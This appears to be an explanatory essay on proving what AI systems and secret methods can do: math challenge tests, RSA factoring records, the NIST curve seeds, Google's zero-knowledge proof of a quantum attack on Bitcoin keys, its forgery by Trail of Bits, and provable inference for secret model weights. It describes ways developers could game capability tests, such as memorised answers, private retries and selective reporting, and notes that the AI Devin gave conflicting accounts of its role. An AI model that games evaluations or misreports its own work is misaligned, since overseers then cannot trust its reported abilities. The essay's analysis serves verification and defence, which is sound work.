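The organisers fixed the questions in advance, but anyone could take part, and participants ran their own tests. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but enforced no rules, so a mathematician could have repaired an AI's argument before posting it. The questions were also not perfectly secret, because the organisers had tried about twenty candidate questions on commercial models. They noted that Google kept such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

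The organisers were much stricter with the next ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes the autonomy of the AI systems as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The organisers ran every test themselves, on rented computers that accepted incoming connections only from their own operator. Each of four systems had one attempt and 24 hours to solve all ten problems. About thirty specialists graded the results without knowing which system had written what. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one system's proof needed no more than minor corrections. No system made substantial progress on one of the other three, a geometry problem.

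The time limit made it harder to pass off human work as an AI's. One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken its contributors four to five weeks, and it used a different approach from theirs. But a time limit only helps if people would need longer than the limit allows. One referee thought a suitable expert could solve another of the ten problems in a few hours.

The organisers could achieve this only because they limited entry to models the public could use and published the code, the logs and the solutions. A state with a secret model could not enter without giving the public access to it. The organisers also still had to place some trust in the companies, because the models ran on the companies' own servers. The organisers sent questions over the internet and saw the answers, but could not see what happened on those servers.

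### Factoring records and the NSA's seeds

RSA Security began publishing large numbers as factoring challenges in 1991, so nobody could have chosen them to suit an AI. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260, one of these numbers. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) gives the size of RSA-260 as 260 digits, or 862 bits. Lu posted a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260", which anyone could confirm with a single division.

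Lu did not explain how he did it, except for a remark about paper and pencil that was perhaps a joke. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that he seemingly used no AI, although Cognition's own AI, Devin, gave conflicting accounts. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the previous record in 2020, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as that record and called the result "certainly feasible". So Lu could have used known methods and a lot of computers.

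Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, says he did it "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, and prints the two primes. Readers can partly check the factorization by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

Those digits don't show that Claude was involved. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) says Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) also says the achievement was coordinating computing power, not a new algorithm. A rival who saw only the primes might have feared a mathematical breakthrough. The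 two records also provide the same evidence, even though one solver credited an AI and the other apparently did not use one.

The third case concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the web. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for it. Each curve came with a seed, an apparently arbitrary 20-byte string whose hash determined part of the curve. The NSA supplied the seeds but never explained them, and some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, in which an NSA employee hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

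In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure. For the curve P-256, the published seed is the 1,842nd string the generator produced after starting from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

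This answer is convincing because it could hardly match by luck. Even trying 8,000 strings for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years would give only about 500 billion candidates, out of more than 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte strings. The recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, which remains unexplained. But it leaves the NSA far too little freedom to have searched for a weak curve as critics had feared.

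Unlike a pair of primes, the answer revealed the whole discovery, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic had made it. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, which solved it in less than 30 minutes. Valsorda's program would give the same result if a person had spent several years solving it. Valsorda's post credits ten Anthropic employees and does not mention Claude.

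The employee also left the story about the joke out of the question. A person who frames a question well contributes to the answer, and this omission may have helped Claude because the story was wrong and could have wasted its time.

### From an answer to an ability

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes the general claim that AI tools will be able to do some research tasks, at some expense, with some level of human supervision and some success rate, but it leaves these important quantities unspecified. A correct answer to one problem shows that the task was possible, but little about the expense, the supervision needed or the success rate.

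Human supervision can be substantial even when the AI does most of the work. Anthropic said that its model largely conducted the research behind the July 2026 attack on the signature scheme HAWK, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that people supplied the direction, the computing resources and extensive verification. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts, in which a researcher complains that the models "need a good amount of prompting" because they assume the problem is impossible, and repeatedly tells the model to look for new attacks. Readers know this only because Anthropic published the prompts. They could not have learned it from the attack, which would recover the same keys if the model had needed no encouragement or if a person had written all of it.

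A time limit restricts human help, but it is less effective against computing power. The owner of 11,000 GPUs could have factored RSA-896 in one day instead of ten. Setting many problems at once works better. Factoring forty numbers of that size in ten days would take about 44,000 GPUs with the same software, while someone with a much faster algorithm would need little extra computing power. The test still would not show how much computing power the solver used, but it would show that the solver had enough to factor such numbers repeatedly.

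A solver can't look up the answer to a new problem, whereas whoever generated the primes for the RSA numbers could in principle have kept them and announced them decades later. But a new problem can still be solvable by adapting an existing proof. One of the First Proof problems closely resembled a theorem that its contributor had already published. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof, and several solutions borrowed his wording without citing him. He had designed the problem so that an AI could not simply quote his theorem, but had said in advance that it might adapt the proof, so the problem was not suited to testing originality.

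An announced solution is weaker evidence of capability if the owner may have left failures unreported. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of solving any one of a set of famous problems. If its owner tries it on 100 of them, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving at least one. An outsider who hears only about a success cannot tell this AI from one that tried a single problem and solved it. The owner can remove this doubt by declaring which problems the AI will attempt and how many attempts it will make, and promising to report every result, before the AI starts.

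A declaration is not enough if the owner chooses the problems, because the owner can solve some in private and then declare only those. Someone else has to choose the problems after the owner has committed to the terms. In 1535 the rivals chose each other's problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests language models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians.

Abouzaid and colleagues say, however, that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and a question cannot be reused once it is published. Ten questions also give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A solver that can handle half of all such questions would get seven or more out of ten right about 17 per cent of the time. Because the examiners must already know the answers, the test cannot easily show that an AI can do what no mathematician can. Open problems could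 show that, but nobody can produce them on demand and guarantee that they have solutions. Yung's factoring test largely avoids this conflict because its verifier can easily produce hard problems whose answers it already knows.

As with factoring, an answer does not show what produced it, even with fresh random problems, a tight deadline and a full record of attempts. A solver working in secret could be an AI or a team of mathematicians. The difference matters to a rival trying to predict what the solver will do next. A team that needed a year for one result may need another year for the next, whereas the owner of a model that needed half an hour can run a thousand copies of it. To show that an AI solved the problem, the prover must tie the answer to a particular model, which requires a proof about the computation as well as its result.

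## What happened when Google proved an attack without publishing it?

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation announced a way for a quantum computer to break the keys that protect Bitcoin with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. Nobody could test the claim with a challenge problem, because no quantum computer is yet large enough to run the attack. Researchers normally support such a claim by publishing the quantum circuit, which is the design for the computation. Google kept the circuit secret and instead published a zero-knowledge proof about it.

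The keys belong to elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve secp256k1, a huge set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A private key is a secret 256-bit number d, and the public key is the point you get by adding d copies of a fixed point. Computing the public key from d is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly recover d from the public key. Shor's algorithm could recover d on a large quantum computer.

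The resources needed for such an attack depend mainly on the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are basic operations that account for most of the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported one circuit with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, in a design with roughly twice as many qubits. The lowest previously published qubit count was about 1,100, but that design needed more than 100 billion gates.

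Google's team had published its earlier attacks on RSA in full. This time, Babbush and colleagues argued that publishing the circuits could help criminals and hostile states. Staying silent also seemed dangerous, because owners of vulnerable systems might think they had plenty of time to replace their cryptography. Publishing only the numbers carried a risk too, because an unsupported claim that someone can break Bitcoin could itself be a kind of attack, by damaging confidence in the currency. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

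### What the program checks

A quantum circuit is a list of simple operations on numbered qubits. A small example in Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* adds 1 to a three-bit number. It flips the left bit if the other two are both 1, then flips the middle bit if the right bit is 1, then flips the right bit. This turns 101 (5 in binary) into 110 (6). The circuit uses three qubits and one Toffoli gate, which is the first operation. Anyone with the list can count the gates and test the circuit on some inputs.

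Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits. However, nearly all the work in Shor's algorithm is adding points on the curve, which is ordinary arithmetic. A quantum computer performs this arithmetic on many values at once, but a simulator can test it on one value at a time. Google therefore proved a claim about a circuit for a single point addition. It wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as input, and ran the program inside a zkVM called SP1.

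1. It computes a hash of the circuit and outputs the hash, which commits Google to that circuit.
2. It feeds the circuit itself into another hash function to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, checks that they are within stated limits, and outputs the limits.

The first circuit was limited to 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (averaged over the tests), and the second to 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Each was also limited to 17 million total operations. The proof shows that the program ran to the end on a circuit with the published hash. It is a proof of knowledge, with the circuit as the witness. Google couldn't have given a proof of ability like Yung's, because that would have required a working machine to solve fresh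 problems.

Step 2 is a version of the Fiat–Shamir step. If Google could choose the test inputs, it could submit a circuit that worked only on those inputs. Because the inputs come from the circuit, any change to the circuit produces a new set. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs passes a single test with probability below 0.99, so its chance of passing all of them is less than

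0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰,

or about 1 in 10³⁹. The chance has to be this small because, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof, a dishonest prover can retry in private, here by making trivial edits to the circuit. Even a prover that tried a billion edits a second for a century would have less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

A circuit that is wrong on only 0.1 per cent of inputs passes all the tests about once in 8,300 attempts, so a prover could easily keep editing it until it passed. Such small faults hardly matter here, because Shor's algorithm still works if a few of the values are wrong.

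The proof also had to hide the circuit. By default, SP1 splits a long computation into pieces, proves each piece and combines the proofs, but these proofs are not zero-knowledge. Google therefore wrapped the combined proof in a Groth16 zkSNARK, which hides the circuit but relies on elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break. The final proof is a short file that anyone can check.

### From one addition to the whole attack

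The proof covers only one point addition, so Babbush and colleagues used a formula based on standard methods to calculate Google's headline figures for the whole attack. In its simplest form, Shor's algorithm needs 512 point additions to break a 256-bit key. A common shortcut called windowing replaces every 16 of these with a single addition, using a point looked up in a table of 65,536 (2¹⁶) precomputed points, which leaves 32 additions. A table lookup can replace the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer can replace the last three, leaving 28.

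Each of the 28 additions requires three lookups, and each lookup costs about as many Toffoli gates as the table has entries. For the first circuit, the total is

(2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) × 28 ≈ 81 million,

which is under the 90 million that Google stated. The same calculation for the second circuit gives about 64 million, under the stated 70 million. Selecting an entry from the table takes 16 more qubits, which brings the two circuits to 1,191 and 1,441 qubits, again just below the stated figures.

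The zero-knowledge proof does not cover this calculation, but readers can check it because other researchers had already published the methods. Errors add up, so if each addition were wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, about a quarter of the values would be wrong after 28 additions, and the attacker might have to run the algorithm more than once.

The zero-knowledge proof doesn't establish Google's most alarming claims, which rest on assumptions about hardware that doesn't exist yet. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, assuming that about 1 operation in 1,000 goes wrong. They also assume that the control system reacts in 10 microseconds, and allow 50 per cent extra for each Toffoli gate. At 15 microseconds each, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. Half of the computation is the same for every key, so an attacker could do it in advance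 and then break a particular key in about 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to steal the money before the payment is recorded.

### A valid proof of a false claim

On 17 April, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own proof, which passed the verification code Google had released. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. Such a circuit can't exist, because adding points requires multiplication, and a circuit of this type can't multiply without Toffoli gates.

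Keegan Ryan, who created the forgery, had found bugs in the program that Google ran inside the zkVM. One bug allowed a malformed circuit file to run Toffoli gates without the program counting them. The program had skipped some safety checks on the file, presumably because each check adds to the computation needed to produce the proof. Another bug allowed a circuit to erase a qubit directly. Real quantum circuits can't do this because each operation has to be reversible. Working around that restriction is much of what makes them hard to design.

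Even with these bugs, the forgery took some work. Ryan's first complete version used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than the smaller of Google's circuits. He got below Google's figure by combining two known ways of dividing large numbers. The finished circuit performed almost 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's, but the program reported a count of zero for them.

The zkVM correctly proved that Google's program had accepted some secret input, but the program didn't check everything Google thought it did. If Ryan had published a circuit and claimed that it had no Toffoli gates, anyone could have looked at it and found millions. The zero-knowledge proof hid those gates, and Trail of Bits points out that nobody could have told the forgery from a proof of a real breakthrough by examining the cryptography.

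Google fixed the program, and the second version of its paper, dated the same day as the forgery, contains new proofs for the same two circuits. The published hashes changed only because Google had started hashing the circuit files directly. For two and a half weeks, the original proof had offered little protection against a dishonest prover who knew about the bugs, so readers were relying on Google's honesty more than they realised, although the forgery did not suggest that Google's circuits were fake. Readers still have to trust that the repaired program has no similar bugs. Trail of Bits conclude that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers.

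Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator, with good documentation and instructions for generating proofs. Such bugs would be harder to find if a prover released as little as possible.

### Other researchers find the circuits

The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits of almost the same size at the beginning of June. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but roughly 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He tested them on 10,000 random inputs and released the code.

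Others soon improved on his design. Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* describes five circuits, which the firm checked with Google's simulator. One of them uses fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than either of Google's circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a point-addition circuit, each building on the others' work. An automatic checker tested every entry. By 26 July, the competitors had cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates by 86 per cent from the starting circuit, to half of Google's best figure. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and the Google paper that withheld the circuits.

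| Circuit for one point addition | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits (secret) | March | 1,175 | 2.70 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates (secret) | March | 1,425 | 2.10 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.39 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.86 million |
| Trail of Bits, fewer qubits and gates than Google's | June | 1,169 | 2.09 million |
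| Long and colleagues, version for a full attack | July | 1,162 | 1.68 million |

The figures are not exactly comparable. The competition's best circuit by late July had 1,151 qubits and 1.30 million Toffoli gates, but its task was slightly easier than what a full attack requires. The table therefore lists a modified version that a full attack could use, which gave the right answer on 99.8 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. Long and colleagues do not claim to have strictly beaten Google, because the rules for counting gates and qubits differ.

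Later entries in the competition included a circuit with fewer than a million Toffoli gates and another with 813 qubits. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, reduced the whole attack to 835 logical qubits, though it needs about 2 billion Toffoli gates. In November, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, cited an estimate of about 1,450 qubits and 40 million gates for the whole attack, compared with Google's estimate of 70 million gates for the same number of qubits. They also showed how to split the attack into 102 shorter runs of 11.9 million gates each, using a circuit from the competition. This makes each run easier for an unreliable machine to complete, but greatly increases the total work.

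### How much had Google already given away?

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher in a blog post, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He wrote that the two designs differed in their details but used the same key ideas. He also admitted that Google had already published the most important idea in an October 2025 paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney and three others had worked on both that paper and the one that withheld the circuits. They knew that anyone who read the October paper with elliptic curves in mind might work out what they had done.

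The idea is a way to do division, the most resource-intensive part of adding two points. The usual method is a form of Euclid's algorithm that repeatedly halves, subtracts and swaps a pair of numbers. Earlier circuits updated a second pair at the same time to build up the answer, so they needed qubits for both pairs. The method in the October paper runs Euclid's algorithm on the first pair alone, keeps a compact record of each step, and then uses the record to repeat the steps on the second pair. That method worked on polynomials, and Schrottenloher adapted it to the numbers that elliptic curves require.

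He also had some help from the figures Google published with its proof. Babbush and colleagues had identified two facts that their statement would reveal. The circuit did ordinary arithmetic on many values at once, and the attack used windowing. They thought neither would surprise an expert, but the qubit counts were informative too. In April, Trail of Bits worked out that one well-known method of division would have needed about 512 extra qubits to stay reversible, so if Google had started from that method, it must have found a way to avoid using them.

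The 250-qubit gap between Google's two circuits was another clue, because it is almost exactly the space needed to store one more 256-bit number. A well-known fast method of addition needs about that much extra space, and Schrottenloher identifies this as the difference between Google's two designs, as it is between his own. He also used the published figures as a target. His basic design had about the right number of qubits but too many gates, so he optimised the arithmetic until the gate count was lower than Google's.

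These clues came from the October paper and from the statement being proved, which a zero-knowledge proof always reveals. None came from a failure of the zero-knowledge property, and nobody extracted the circuit from the proof file. Google could have revealed less by proving a looser statement, such as that it had a circuit for the whole attack with fewer than 2,000 qubits and 150 million gates. That would still have improved on earlier work, and it would have hidden the gap between the two designs, but defenders would have had a less accurate idea of how soon they needed to act.

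### Gidney's case against the method

Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier and planned to publish it as usual. Some people objected that this might help attackers more than defenders, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. He was happy to try it, partly because he had always wanted to publish such a proof. By June he had decided it was the wrong approach, for three reasons.

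Refusing to share a solution makes people curious about it, and so few people work on quantum computing that publicity could increase the number studying a particular problem a hundredfold. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Google's announcement as one of two bombshells that week. Gidney also reported that people were setting up a public challenge on point addition as a direct result of Google's paper.

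He also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. Researchers usually don't know whether a better method exists, so they may give up early or never start. A convincing proof removes that doubt. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the purpose of the proof is to convince people that the solution exists.

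Gidney's last reason is that the proof identifies someone who knows the secret, so a criminal or government that wants the method knows whom to threaten. This was not a serious danger for Google in 2026, when nobody had a machine that could run the attack. If such machines existed, Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to run the attack with far fewer resources.

He concludes that the method has negligible benefits and that researchers should publish openly. Trail of Bits are less sure, because without seeing the circuits they can't judge whether secrecy was justified. But they note that a proof can show people that they need to act without giving defenders the technical details they may need. In ordinary software security, researchers typically publish those details about 30 days after a fix becomes available. They add that other researchers can't build on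 a result they can't see.

The case for the proof is strongest when the alternatives are silence or an unsupported claim. Defenders learned how large a quantum computer they had to worry about, and after the repair they had better evidence than Google's word. The proof also gave them two months before anyone published a comparable circuit. That is short compared with the years it takes to replace cryptography, and Google's own deadline for doing so is 2029. But the delay did not set attackers back, since they had no quantum computer to use.

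### Did the proof speed up replication?

The timing suggests that the announcement helped. Before the announcement, the October paper had been public for more than five months, and no one outside Google had published an elliptic-curve circuit based on its idea. Someone published one within about two months after the announcement.

Schrottenloher might well have found the circuits anyway. He was already an expert on the problem and had co-written the earlier design that used about 1,100 qubits. Part of that design closely resembles how he runs Euclid's algorithm in the new circuits. Other groups were also making progress. Luo's team posted an earlier version of its work only days after Google's announcement, probably too soon for it to be a response.

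It is also hard to separate the effect of the proof from that of the announcement. Google's researchers had a strong record in this field, so many specialists would probably have believed the figures without a proof. The proof may have persuaded some sceptics that the problem was worth their time, but the publicity and precise targets would have attracted people without it. The open circuits probably appeared sooner because of the announcement as a whole, perhaps by months, but the proof probably accounts for only a small part of this.

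The case is also a poor test of how long a zero-knowledge proof can protect a method, because much of the method was already public. The forgery in April revealed nothing about Google's circuits, and Schrottenloher's paper did not appear until June, although Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Gidney says the team didn't expect the secret to last the year, though Trail of Bits had taken the use of a proof as a sign that Google was confident nobody else would find the same improvement independently. Quantum circuits share adders, multipliers and other parts, so an improvement to one circuit often helps with another. Google would also have had to withhold a paper about something else to protect its elliptic-curve circuits for longer.

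## Can a developer prove what a secret model can do?

A language model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Many developers keep their weights secret, since anyone who copied them would have the model. A developer can still prove that secret weights produced a particular answer by publishing a commitment to the weights, then using the weights as the witness in a zero-knowledge proof. Researchers call this provable inference, where "inference" means running a trained model.

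Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that users can't tell whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the reply. A proof that a particular model produced a reply could also tie test answers to a secret model. The First Proof organisers had no such proof, so they had to trust the companies whose servers ran the models.

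### Why the developer must commit first

Suppose a state wants to prove that its secret model can solve a certain kind of problem. The test would run as follows.

1. The two sides agree on the kind of question, the number of questions, the instructions that go with each one, and how to mark the answers.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
3. The verifier draws the test questions at random and sends them.
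4. The model answers them.
5. The developer proves in zero-knowledge that the committed weights gave those answers.
6. The verifier checks the proofs and marks the answers, which gives the score.

If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the developer could have experts write the answers, train the model to repeat them, and then commit to the weights. The proofs in step 5 would still be valid, because the committed weights would give those answers. A model with hundreds of billions of weights can easily store 200 memorised solutions.

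A developer might replace the live verifier with questions generated from a hash of the commitment, much as Google generated its test inputs from its circuit. But the developer could then retry in private, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof, by making tiny changes to one weight until the hash produced questions the model happened to do well on. A model that can solve half of all problems has about a 1 in 350 chance of solving at least 120 in a set of 200. A developer who tried a thousand sets would probably find one on which the model scored that high.

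The developer also mustn't control the model's random choices. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and usually picks at random among those with high scores. If the proof showed only that each token was a plausible pick, the developer could run the model many times and submit the best reply. A person who knew the answer could also steer the model towards it by choosing the more helpful token wherever two were about equally likely. One solution is to require the token with the highest score every time, so that each question has only one valid reply. Another is for the verifier to send a random number with the questions and require the model's choices to be determined by that number.

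*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that lets a developer publish a score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Users can later challenge the developer to show that a particular answer came from the same weights. The largest models in the demonstration were small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A proved score would mean little to a suspicious rival if the developer already had the questions, so the verifier draws new ones in step 3.

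The later challenges address a different risk, that the developer passes the test with one model and then runs another. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running, and that this would be useful to auditors who need to know whether their results still apply. A state facing a threat needs this less, because it mainly wants to know whether a model with the ability exists.

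### How a neural network becomes provable

Most of the computation in running a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer of the network multiplies a table of numbers X, with one row for each token, by a table of weights W to get a new table Y. Checking Y by repeating the multiplication would be extremely slow inside a proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a much faster check and uses it to build a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights.

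Suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random number z, such as 10, and uses its powers to combine the four entries of Y into one number:

19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³ = 54,539.

It then combines the columns of X and the rows of W in a matching way:

(1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z) = 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539.

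The two results agree for every z if Y is correct, but only for a few values of z if Y is wrong. A prover who knew that z would be 10 could raise the 22 by 10 and lower the 43 by 1, and the errors would cancel, though they wouldn't if z were 11. The prover must therefore commit to Y before it learns z, and the verifier must choose z from a range so large that a wrong Y practically never passes. In a zkSNARK, the Fiat–Shamir hash supplies z, and the prover shows that the equation holds for committed tables that the verifier never sees.

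For 1,000 tokens and a weight table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the full multiplication takes 25 billion small multiplications. The work needed for the check is roughly proportional to the number of entries in X and W, which is 30 million in total. Most of those entries are weights, and Wang's system can reuse its proof about the weights for later questions.

The steps between the multiplications are harder to prove. They include square roots, divisions and exponentials, which don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications of whole numbers, the only operations that proof systems handle efficiently. The prover can instead supply the result and show that it is right. To prove that the square root of 150, rounded down, is 12, the prover shows that 12² is at most 150 and that 13² is more. Wang uses this method for a step that rescales each row of numbers. For functions such as exponentials,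 the usual method is a lookup table. Someone calculates a list of inputs and outputs in advance, and the prover shows that each pair it used is on the list.

Ordinary AI chips also use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that models can reply differently to the same question even when they always choose the token with the highest score. A proof has to specify every rounding step, and proving those steps takes a lot of work.

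Most systems convert the model's floating-point numbers to whole numbers, which loses some precision. In *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead prove floating-point arithmetic directly. Their method made the proof's equations for some non-linear steps up to a thousand times smaller, but they tested it on small standard tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits.

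For a customer, a whole-number version is a nuisance because its replies may differ from those of the model the company runs. This difference matters less in a test of ability, because the developer can commit to the whole-number version and have that version tested. If the conversion makes the model worse, the developer gets a lower score than it deserves, but the verifier doesn't overestimate the model.

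### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-weight model. Meta has published the weights, so the test didn't protect a real secret, but the proofs would hide the weights of a private model.

The most detailed press account, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), explains how the system works. The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. After the model answers a question, the prover reruns the calculation, records every multiplication, rounding and non-linear step, and proves that the record is consistent with the committed weights. FlashProve used a version of Maverick that had its weights rounded to 4 bits each and was converted to use only whole-number arithmetic.

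Maverick is a "mixture of experts" model, which reduces the amount of computation to prove. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only one expert and one block that all tokens share. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active for any one token. FlashProve proves that the active experts' computation was correct and that the model routed each token to the correct experts, without revealing which experts ran.

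A proof for one request of 1,024 tokens took 58 seconds on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Proving 24 requests together took 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and a computer without a GPU can check it in 17 seconds.

The figure of 110 counts every token in the request, including the user's question. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply. When the team checked whole replies, the proving time did not measurably change. If only the tokens in those replies are counted, the rate was about 39 a second.

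Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt all at once. The ratio depended on how busy the comparison system was. It should be lower for tests in which the model writes long answers, because writing a reply token by token generally uses a GPU less efficiently than prefill.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf was slower partly because it ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much less powerful than an H100. But the size of a proof doesn't depend on the hardware, and FlashProve's is about 5,000 times smaller.

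The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, also on one H100 but with sequences of about 16,000 tokens. That would be impressive, since long sequences are one of FlashProve's main weaknesses. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, as of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not run the test themselves. Attestable had also not said which proof system it used, so nobody could review its soundness.

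FlashProve is much more open to inspection. Its designers stated and proved its main security properties in Lean. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two programs for checking proofs. One is fast. The other is slow, but a Lean proof shows that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof. A state deciding whether to give in to a threat could tolerate the delay of using the slow one.

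This addresses, but doesn't rule out, the kind of mistake that let Trail of Bits forge Google's proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so a person still has to read the Lean statements and check that they mean what they should. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights.

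The proofs also don't hide the model's architecture, such as its number of layers and experts. A rival would learn roughly how large the model is and how its parts fit together, which a developer might also want to keep secret. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

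### What a full test would cost

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, so today it could support only a test with short questions and answers. For 200 such questions, the developer would need nine batches of up to 24 requests, which take about 33 minutes on one H100. The verifier would download 3.8 gigabytes of proofs and check them in just under an hour.

Models do much better on hard problems when they can reason at length first. Suppose the model writes 50,000 tokens on each of 200 problems, or 10 million tokens in total. At 110 tokens a second, proving them would take about 25 hours on one H100. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the bill is about $76. (The slower rate of 39 doesn't apply here, because nearly all the tokens in such a long transcript are the model's own.)

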